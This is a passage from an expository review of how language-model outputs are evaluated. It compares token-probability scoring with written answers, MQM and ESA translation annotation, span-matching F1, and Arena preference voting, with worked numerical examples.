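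The likeliest letter also changed more easily with the prompt than the written answer did. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's likeliest letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. In five of the six models, written answers were also more consistent when the options changed order. This weakens the argument in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* that likelihood scoring reduces the influence of order and phrasing, at least where the evaluator compares the probabilities of letters. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust, except in the one model whose likeliest letters and written answers usually matched.

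### Results from later models

Later models still often begin their answers with something other than an option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) found that the most likely first token of Llama-3.1-8B was an option letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Yet choosing the most likely of the four letters gave 63.1% accuracy, so the letters' relative probabilities still carried a good deal of information, even though the model would rarely write a letter first.

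Starting the model's reply with a fixed phrase ending in "my answer is:" raised the share of valid first tokens to 99.3% and accuracy to 68.4%. For Phi-4-14B, the same phrase raised the valid share only from 10.7% to 41.2%. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, a larger difference than many between model generations.

The choice of method could still change model rankings substantially in 2026. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) scored eight open-weight models on a set of cybersecurity questions, first by token probabilities and then by written answers. Six of the models' scores differed by no more than about five points between the two methods. However, Gemma-4-31B fell from 86.6% by probabilities to 45.7% by written answers, and from first place to seventh. Qwen3.6-35B rose from 59.2% to 85.9%, and from seventh place to joint first.

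Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Likelihood scoring prevents this, which probably explains the model's low score. Gemma-4's problem seems to be the format of its replies. On another test in the same study, the answer-reading program could interpret only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, but the model got 70.9% right with standardized prompts and scoring. Neither method was consistently the better measure of what a model could do.

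When a model reasons before answering, its first token may reveal little about the final answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and then finish the solution. One base model got 70% of problems right after its most likely token and 55% after its 20th most likely. Gemma4-31B-it, an instruction-tuned model, put nearly all its probability on one first token, but its accuracy was almost the same whichever token it had to start with.

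Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compared the two methods across 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. They turned every option for 88,910 questions into a full statement and checked whether the correct statement had the lowest perplexity. Small models often did better on this test than when they picked an option in writing. As models grew, accuracy on written answers rose steeply and overtook accuracy on statement ranking, which improved slowly. In models trained to follow instructions, written answers overtook ranking at smaller sizes.

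The researchers suggest that this training mainly teaches models to act on preferences they already have. But the comparison also changes what the model sees, because a model sees all the options when it picks one but only a single statement when it scores one. In a control experiment with 51 models, ordinary likelihood scoring with the options in view improved with model size much as written answers did. Seeing the options therefore seems to matter more than whether the evaluator reads probabilities or text. The statement scores also had no correction for fluency, so the problem with "whirlpool bath" may have lowered them.

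### Models with private probabilities

All these comparisons need token probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Berriche and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on written answers because the services they used did not return these probabilities. Bondielli and colleagues used only open-weight models and excluded reasoning models. There is therefore the least evidence about the kind of model that now leads most benchmarks.

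Comparing an open model's probabilities with a closed model's text changes both the model and the scoring method, so the result can't show how much each contributed. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) made this kind of comparison on the task of identifying the correct scientific hypothesis among 16. An open model with one billion parameters, scored by a method based on its raw token scores, beat a much larger proprietary model that had to rank the hypotheses in writing.

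### Fixed sentences and free text

Outside multiple choice, evaluators often compare the probabilities of sentences that differ in one word. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, tested this approach on misgendering, the use of the wrong pronouns for a person. They converted three data sets into two forms each. In one form, they checked which pronoun made a fixed sentence most probable. In the other, the model continued a text, and a program checked the first pronoun in the continuation.

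Across six models, token probabilities and written answers led to conflicting verdicts in 20.2% of cases. The correlation between the verdicts was close to zero on one data set of ready-made sentences, but mostly between 0.4 and 0.75 on a data set whose fixed sentences came from the models' own writing. Some of that agreement results from the method itself, because a model that has just written "she" in a sentence is likely to assign "she" a high probability there.

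Two of the researchers also read 2,400 of the generated texts. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating a name, or used words such as "girl" for someone whose stated pronouns were "he/him". The automatic check, which looked at the first pronoun, missed both, so the written answers were a reliable standard only when a person read them.

### Teacher forcing in tests of model editing

Teacher forcing can also exaggerate success. Model editing changes a single fact in a trained model without fully retraining it. Researchers usually tested it by counting how many tokens of the correct answer the edited model predicted under teacher forcing. If the new answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that gets "Horacio" wrong can still get credit for "Coppola".

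In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions the models had answered wrongly before editing. Average success was 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% when the models wrote their own answers and another model judged them.

The two tests differ in four ways, so the researchers changed one element at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Averaging their results for five editing methods gives this sequence:

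| Change, added to those above it | Average success |
|---|---|
| Usual test | 97% |
| Put instructions before the question | 80% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 61% |
| Judge the answer right or wrong instead of counting tokens | 54% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 34% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered the score by 19 points, and letting the model continue past the length of the reference answer lowered it by 20. Without the instructions, these drops were 4 and 61 points. Teacher forcing therefore explains only part of the drop. The usual test also cut off everything after the expected answer, including endless repetition and false additions. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, an edited model correctly began "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

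### Loss and free-running error side by side

Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, report both kinds of score for small networks trained to continue a repeating string of letters. In the free-running test, a network writes 100 letters from its own output. These are the results for four designs of similar size on the most complex strings, with eight runs each:

| Design | Teacher-forced loss | Runs with all 100 letters right | Average edit distance |
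|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.056 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| GRU | 0.047 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 7 of 8 | 0.005 |
| RWKV | 0.039 | 5 of 8 | 0.134 |

In this table, lower loss is associated with worse free-running output. Eight runs are too few to establish a general ranking, and two other designs had both low loss and perfect output.

Chen and colleagues attribute such gaps to early errors that become part of the context for later predictions. This cannot explain the count of perfect runs, because a run is no longer perfect after its first error, whatever follows. The same objection applies to self-conditioning. The loss differs from the count because it averages over many predictions, takes account of confidence, and covers an earlier part of the string.

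Edit distance, here roughly the share of letters that need changing, shows the effect of early errors. The Transformer's one failed run had an edit distance of about 4%, so it made a few mistakes and otherwise kept to the pattern. RWKV's three failed runs averaged about 36%. The two designs had nearly the same teacher-forced loss, so the loss did not reveal this difference.

### Semantic entropy

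Token probabilities are an imperfect warning of false answers, partly because a low one may reflect doubt about the wording, not about the fact. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar addressed this by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the sampled answers that express it, rescaled so that all the meanings add up to 1. Then:

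semantic entropy = −[p(meaning 1) × log p(meaning 1) + p(meaning 2) × log p(meaning 2) + …]

Suppose a model is asked for the daily limit of paracetamol tablets and gives ten equally likely answers, each worded differently. Entropy over the wordings is ln 10, or 2.30, whatever the answers mean. Semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, is zero if all ten answers mean eight tablets, and ln 2, or 0.69, if five mean eight and five mean a dangerous twelve.

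In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and three colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUC for picking out wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. A simpler version counts how many sampled answers share each meaning and needs no token probabilities, so it also works on closed models.

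Semantic entropy detects errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model has learned the wrong limit and answers "twelve" every time, semantic entropy is zero and the error goes undetected. The method also requires several generations for each question and a second model to compare their meanings.

### Locating a false detail

Semantic entropy gives one value per question, which works best for short answers. Ten 100-word answers about paracetamol would probably all differ in some detail, so each would form its own group and the entropy would reach its maximum even if every answer were correct. To find a false word in a long answer, an evaluator needs a score for each part of it.

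Obeso and colleagues trained detectors on labelled names, dates and similar details. The detectors read the model's internal activity at each token as it writes, so they can flag a token such as "twelve" immediately, without further samples. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, they reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.91, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for token probabilities. A detector could also catch an error that the model repeats every time, provided that the model's internal activity differs from when it states something true.

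Even a good detector raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 details are false, and a detector flags 70% of the false details and 10% of the true ones. It flags 35 false details and 95 true ones, so only 27% of its warnings are correct.

The detectors also need labels that are expensive to collect, though Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model could train detectors for another. In addition, the detectors need access to the model's internal activity, which companies with closed models share even less often than token probabilities.

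## Human annotators marking errors and rating whole texts

Researchers check most automatic scores against human judgments, and people can also score a text in small pieces or as a whole. Some of the most detailed comparisons of the two methods come from machine translation. Annotators usually work through a document one segment (a sentence or paragraph) at a time, either rating each one or marking its errors.

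### Direct assessment

Direct assessment, in which annotators rate a whole text from 0 to 100, became the official human score at WMT in 2017. Annotators compare each translated segment with the source text or a reference translation before rating it. The organizers drop annotators who fail quality checks and average the remaining ratings for each system.

Some annotators are stricter than others or use more of the scale, so the organizers also compute a standardized score:

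standardized score = (rating − annotator's average rating) ÷ standard deviation of that annotator's ratings

If one annotator's ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and another's average 60 with a standard deviation of 20, an 85 from the first and an 80 from the second both have a z-score of +1.

Standardizing the ratings can decide the ranking when systems are close. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reproduces both the raw and standardized ratings from WMT's 2020 Chinese-to-English evaluation. DeepMind's system had the highest raw average but came sixth after standardization, while VolcTrans went from fifth to first. The raw averages of all eight machine systems were within 1.5 points of one another.

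### MQM

MQM came out of two European research projects. It offers a long menu of error types from which each user picks the relevant ones. In the version that Freitag and colleagues designed for general translation, an annotator:

1. reads each segment next to its source, in the context of the whole document;
2. highlights every error, or the five most severe if there are more;
3. gives each error a type, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar;
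4. gives each error a severity.

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is noticeable but does not change the meaning, and a neutral mark records a matter of taste. Fixed weights then turn the marks into penalty points:

| Mark | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
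| Neutral mark | 0 |

Suppose three annotators mark a paragraph in which the translator has wrongly written that a patient could "not" leave the hospital. The first marks the "not" as a major error, an awkward phrase as a minor error and a wrong quotation mark as a minor punctuation error, for a total of 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1 points. The second misses the quotation mark and gives 6 points. The third notices only the awkward phrase and gives 1. The paragraph's score is the average, 4.4, and lower scores are better.

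The weights chosen for major and minor errors can change which system ranks higher. If system A makes one major error per segment and system B makes seven minor ones, weights of 5 and 1 give A 5 penalty points and B 7, so A ranks higher. Raising the weight of a major error to 10 gives A 10 points and puts B ahead.

The weight given to major errors can also change the ranking of real systems. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, a system called OPPO averaged 4.41 penalty points per segment for major errors and 0.81 for minor ones. THUNLP averaged 4.61 and 0.75, so OPPO ranked higher. If each major error counted for 1 point instead of 5, major errors would add only 0.88 points for OPPO and 0.92 for THUNLP. THUNLP would then rank higher, with a total of 1.67 to OPPO's 1.69. The margin is tiny, as are many in such competitions.

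MQM's general guidelines recommend weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected annotators to disagree about it. They tried major weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. This statistical criterion doesn't take harm into account. Under these weights, a wrong daily limit for paracetamol and a misleading job title can both receive a 5-point penalty.

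### Professional translators and the 2020 rankings

Freitag and colleagues at Google applied this scheme to WMT 2020 translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. They used ten sets of translations for each language pair. People wrote three of the English-to-German sets and two of the Chinese-to-English sets. Six professional translators worked on each pair, and three of them marked each segment.

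The study also had crowd workers and a separate group of professional translators rate whole segments from 0 to 6. These extra ratings make it possible to tell the effect of changing the annotators from the effect of marking errors. The table gives the ranks for English to German, where WMT's own ratings came from researchers and translators:

| Translation | WMT, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
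|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Human P's rank changed the most. Its writers had paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could. WMT's annotators ranked it last, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert annotators favor literal translations, which are easier to check. The Chinese-to-English rankings changed even more. WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine, but under MQM the two human translations took the top two places, and the two rankings were negatively correlated.

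Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the standard, so a low correlation with it does not by itself show that the WMT ratings were wrong. The second group of professionals' ratings of whole segments are better evidence, because they gave the same order as MQM except for one neighboring pair in German and one tie in Chinese.

Professionals who marked no errors also arrived at the new ranking, so marking errors did not produce it. The annotators' expertise probably mattered most, but other conditions differed too. WMT averaged less than one usable rating per segment, compared with three for the professionals, and its Chinese-to-English annotators compared each translation with a reference instead of the source.

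The marks did add detail that a developer can act on, unlike a rating of 3.95 out of 6. Machine translations into German lost 4.3 times as many points for mistranslation as human translations did, but human translations lost more points for adding things that were not in the source. Among the machine systems, Tohoku lost the fewest points for accuracy and eTranslation lost the fewest for fluency.

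The two methods agreed much less about single segments than about systems. The correlation between the professionals' ratings and MQM was only about 0.5 by Kendall's tau, which measures how often two sets of scores put a pair of items in the same order. The MQM annotators also varied in strictness. For Chinese, the strictest gave 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, despite similar workloads. Even so, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese and calls this significantly better than agreement on plain ratings.

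### Error Span Annotation

MQM is slow, and trained annotators can cost twice as much as ordinary translators. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cheaper procedure, ESA, that combines marking with rating. The annotator marks each error as major or minor, without naming its type, and then rates the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. The segment's score is that final rating, which WMT (2025) describes as a direct assessment "primed" by the marking.

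Using the rating avoids two problems with adding up penalties. A sum grows with the length of the text, so a paragraph twice as long with the same rate of errors gets twice the penalty. One mistake can also need several marks. In a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension", the system chose a verb that means typing something in. That verb takes a different auxiliary, so the annotator had to mark both words.

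Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator from WMT 2023, using WMT's existing MQM scores as the standard. ESA put 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs in the same order as the standard, and so did a second round of MQM by new annotators. Direct assessment did worse, as did ESA when the researchers calculated scores from the error marks instead of using the final ratings.

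For single segments, the benefit of marking errors is hard to see. The correlation with the MQM standard was 0.23 and 0.25 for two rounds of ESA, 0.21 for direct assessment, which is a plain rating, and 0.19 for a new round of MQM by different people. All of these are low, and the new MQM round did slightly worse than the plain rating.

The median segment took 29 seconds with ESA and 38 with MQM, a saving of 23%. Averaging each annotator's median gives 34 and 49 seconds, or nearly a third less time with ESA. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA is also more consistent, but their evidence is mixed. When annotators scored the same texts again two months later, the Pearson correlation between their old and new scores was higher for ESA (0.40 versus 0.19), but Kendall's tau was higher for MQM (0.21 versus 0.15).

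The study also checked the annotators' attention by replacing part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators rated the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases but marked the damaged words in only 56%. MQM annotators marked them in 76% of cases, and the original scored higher in 78%. ESA annotators can evidently lower a rating for an error they haven't marked, so the rating may be right even when the marks are incomplete.

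WMT now relies on ESA. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) used it for most language pairs and found that human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs, a sharp change from Freitag and colleagues' results for 2020. For 2026, WMT announced another procedure based on ESA, with contrastive evaluation, in which annotators judge competing translations against each other (WMT, 2026).

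### Clause-by-clause ratings of summaries

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared fine and coarse human scoring of whether source documents supported their summaries. They first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people evaluate such summaries, and 37 of those had people judge each summary as a whole.

Their experiment covered 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, some by models and some by people. For the coarse score, three annotators rated each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. For the fine score, the researchers cut each summary into short units, mostly clauses, and three annotators judged whether the source supported each one. The score was the percentage of supported units. The table shows how far annotators' scores for the same summary typically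 differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Whole-summary rating | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement comes from averaging. If an annotator has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each clause, the score of a 25-clause summary has a standard deviation of 6 points, because most of the mistakes cancel out. A single rating of the whole summary doesn't average out mistakes this way. The scales may also have contributed, since neighboring ratings on a five-point scale are at least 20 points apart once converted. For the stories, the researchers reused ratings from an earlier study, so different people gave the coarse and fine scores.

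Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but the clause scores gave more certainty for the same number of summaries. On the articles, the average uncertainty in the correlation between automatic metrics and human scores fell from 0.35 to 0.15.

Judging every clause of a long summary is expensive, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what would happen if annotators judged only a random sample. Scores based on half of the clauses still correlated with the full scores (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40%. With 30% or fewer of the clauses, annotators of the article summaries differed more than they did when rating whole summaries.

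Sampling worked for the summaries because they contained many errors. It is much riskier when errors are rare, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. In the paracetamol answer, one of the 12 claims is false, so an annotator who checks a random half of the claims has a 50% chance of never seeing it.

### Disagreement about where the errors are

Annotators agree far less when they have to find the errors themselves. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared three independent rounds of MQM on translations from WMT 2023. F1 between human annotators was only 0.51, even when any overlap counted as a match regardless of error type or severity. It was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors and 0.19 for awkward style. On the ESA marks from WMT 2025, overlap was 0.45.

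Even the same person often marks errors differently the second time. When Kocmi and colleagues' MQM annotators marked the same texts again after two months, only 29% of the errors overlapped with a mark from the other session, and only 8% also had the same severity and detailed type.

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) found even lower agreement on short summaries of hotel descriptions. Two groups of crowd workers marked statements that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. For longer descriptions, F1 between the groups was 0.20 when both the words and the error type had to match, and 0.34 when the marks only had to overlap. For shorter descriptions, the scores were 0.11 and 0.28.

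Carelessness explains some of this. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, even though they were offered a bonus for passing, and experts who reviewed a sample found no error in slightly over half of the marked spans. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error. But the WMT annotators were professionals, and they disagreed a good deal too.

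Marking error spans is also hard because annotators have to decide both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends, as *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. In one of Krishna and colleagues' experiments, annotators only had to judge a given clause, which the researchers had sometimes altered by changing a name or adding a negation. The annotators were right 93% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71. Not having to choose boundaries may have helped, though planted errors are also probably easier to recognize than natural ones.

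Showing annotators two translations of the same text together can improve agreement. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yixiao Song and others in which this made error marks more consistent. This side-by-side format may also help WMT's contrastive evaluation.

### Strict and lenient span matching

Agreement figures for spans depend heavily on what counts as a match. Strict matching requires the same boundaries, and often the same error type. Lenient matching accepts any overlap, sometimes even a single character. A third option gives credit in proportion to the overlap, for example by calculating F1 over words.

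If one annotator marks only "twelve" in the paracetamol answer, the three rules score a second annotator's mark as follows:

| Second annotator's mark | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 | F1 over words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "twelve" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "twelve tablets in 24 hours" | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The whole answer | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strict matching counts a mark that is slightly too long as a complete failure, while lenient matching rewards an annotator who marks everything. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, found that seemingly similar matching rules can rank error detectors quite differently, and they recommend partial credit for partial overlap. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) uses a more lenient rule as its main measure because it aims to test whether two annotators found the same error, even if they marked different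 boundaries.

Strict matching has a further flaw, which Ortmann (2022), in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, calls a double penalty. A mark with the wrong boundary counts as two errors, since the correct span is missing and an incorrect one is present. An annotator who leaves the span unmarked makes only one error. The effect on F1 follows from this form of the formula:

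F1 = 2 × correct marks ÷ (2 × correct marks + errors)

If a text has two errors and annotator A marks one exactly but misses the other, A's F1 is 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.67. If annotator B marks one exactly but includes an extra word in the other, B's F1 is 2 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.50. B found more errors but scores lower, so a system tuned on this measure could learn to skip uncertain cases.

Ortmann solves this by counting a boundary error once, as half a missing mark and half an extra one. This raises B's score to 0.67, the same as A's. An evaluator who cares little about boundaries can also treat the mark as half correct. That leaves half an error and gives B an F1 of 3 ÷ (3 + 0.5) = 0.86.

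Ortmann tried the single-penalty rule on three language-analysis tasks, and F1 rose by 1 to 4 points. Boundary errors made up 14% of the errors in finding names but 59% of those in dividing sentences into phrases, a difference that the traditional count did not show. Because the new rule gives higher scores, Ortmann advises researchers to report the traditional scores as well.

### Why totals can agree when marks do not

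Annotators can disagree about where the errors are and still rank systems in the same order, because the total score does not depend on the errors' location. MQM also ignores the length of the marked text, so marking "twelve" receives the same penalty as marking "twelve tablets in 24 hours".

Suppose every text by system A has four errors and every text by system B has three. Each annotator has a 50% chance of marking each error and never marks anything else. Two annotators then share about half of their marks, which gives an F1 of 0.5, close to what Almaghout and colleagues found. If an annotator reads one text from each system, A's text will have more marks only 50% of the time, the same number 27% of the time and fewer 23% of the time. Over 200 texts from each system, the annotator will almost certainly mark more errors in A's texts.

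A difference in strictness between annotators also does little harm to the ranking of systems if it affects all systems equally. WMT's original 2023 annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, and Kocmi and colleagues' new MQM annotators marked only 0.53 on the same texts. The two groups still put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order.

Agreement on averages doesn't extend to individual texts. Almaghout and colleagues found that agreement between human scores for single segments mostly fell below a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667, a common minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. However, they doubt this threshold is realistic for translation.

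The example also assumes that errors are equally noticeable in both systems. If B's mistakes read more fluently, annotators may overlook more of them. They would then agree with each other but overrate B, and using more texts would not correct this, just as it does not correct BLEU's bias against paraphrases.

### What marking leaves out

Annotators cannot highlight an omission in the translation because the words are missing. Freitag and colleagues have annotators mark the missing passage in the source instead, while ESA provides a special tag. Annotators still often disagree about omissions with both methods. Between human annotators, F1 was 0.36 for omissions on the MQM data from WMT 2023 and 0.20 for missing content on the ESA data from WMT 2025.

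Tone is similarly difficult to mark because it often belongs to the whole text. On the WMT 2023 data, human agreement on errors of register, such as overly informal pronouns, was 0.00. Yet people can agree almost perfectly on a fault that affects every sentence. In 2025, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. WMT told annotators to give a translation in the wrong language a score of zero, so marking individual words would have added nothing. Agreement on the scores exceeded 0.90.

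Error counts also don't measure whether a text is useful. "Ask a pharmacist how much paracetamol you can take" contains no errors, so it would get a perfect score, but it doesn't answer the question. *LongEval*'s clause scores likewise measure only whether the source supports each clause, so a summary could score 100% while leaving out the end of the story. Krishna and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to coherence or to the choice of what to include.

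Annotators can penalize such faults in ESA's final rating, but they may not, because they have just spent most of their time looking for errors in individual words and phrases.

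## Preference votes on whole responses

When people vote on which of two whole responses they prefer, their votes reflect whether each response answers the question. For example, most people who ask how much paracetamol they can take would prefer an answer that gives the dose to one that contains no errors but only refers them to a pharmacist.

The best-known collection of such votes comes from Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. The site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in its first nine months, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

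### From votes to a ranking

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score. On Arena's scale:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, the formula puts A 100 points ahead. If B wins 76% of its votes against C, B is 200 points ahead of C. The three scores could then be 1,300, 1,200 and 1,000, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 85% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Real votes rarely fit any set of scores exactly, so a program looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, which is the same as minimizing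 loss over votes instead of tokens.

Ranking models by a single score treats a model's lead as the same whatever people ask. Chiang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 600 points. It won only 53% of those on film recommendations, a lead of about 20. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of requests visitors make.

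The formula also needs a winner for each vote, so the analysis of Arena votes in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both are bad" votes. A ranking made this way shows which model people like better, but not whether they find its answers acceptable.

### The case for judging the whole response

Voters don't need a reference answer, so votes can be used to score poems, travel plans and personal advice, which have no single correct answer. The voter is also the person who asked, so they can weigh an omission against a clumsy sentence based on what they needed the answer for. People who design annotation schemes have to set those weights in advance.

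Some evidence suggests that overall judgments do reflect unhelpfulness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of fault. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered the rating, and refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Although the raters gave scores instead of votes, they were also judging whole responses.

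Preferences are also more stable over time than absolute verdicts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

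Over the same 15 months, the models on the site improved substantially. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from the end of the period would score 78% against one from the start, a lead of about 220 points. The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site still rose from 19.4% to 20.6%. A leaderboard would show that the models improved, but not that voters were dissatisfied with both responses about as often as before.

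### Expert comparisons of finished work

Arena's visitors mostly ask short questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of comparison for professional work. The OpenAI team had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the finished work includes spreadsheets, slide decks and design files.

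For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's finished work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, matched or beat the human 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

The experts also had to explain their choices. Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, a difference that a win rate doesn't show. In another test, the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for layout problems and other faults before submitting them, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Layout matters in a client presentation, but a firm choosing a model for calculations needs to know how many of the wins came from layout.

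A win rate also counts every loss equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the human. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% of all verdicts were "catastrophic", which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. That is roughly what one would expect, given that any two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons.

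All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best models. The researchers planned to add interactive tasks and note that a strong model's work could eventually replace the human's as the baseline. That would keep the test from becoming too easy, but win rates would no longer measure how models compare with professionals.

### Confident writing and factual errors

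A vote shows which response someone preferred but not why, and it is poor evidence that the response is true, because voters may not check. To find out how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge a sample of Arena comparisons, using a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

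The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 Turbo took part in every comparison in the sample and won most of them. If no verdict was a tie, a voter and a student who each chose GPT-4 Turbo as often as these did would agree on 67% to 75% of comparisons by chance. A single vote is therefore weak evidence about a single answer. But the students and voters all put GPT-4 Turbo far ahead, so the ranking held up, much as translation rankings do when annotators disagree about individual errors.

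Hosking and colleagues' ratings point to the same weakness. A factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal did. To see whether tone was hiding errors, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with great authority. Crowd workers then checked the texts for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves:

| Style | Texts with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
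|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style and were testing their own hypothesis. But the two sets of error rates move in opposite directions across the styles, and for assertive texts they differ by more than a factor of ten.

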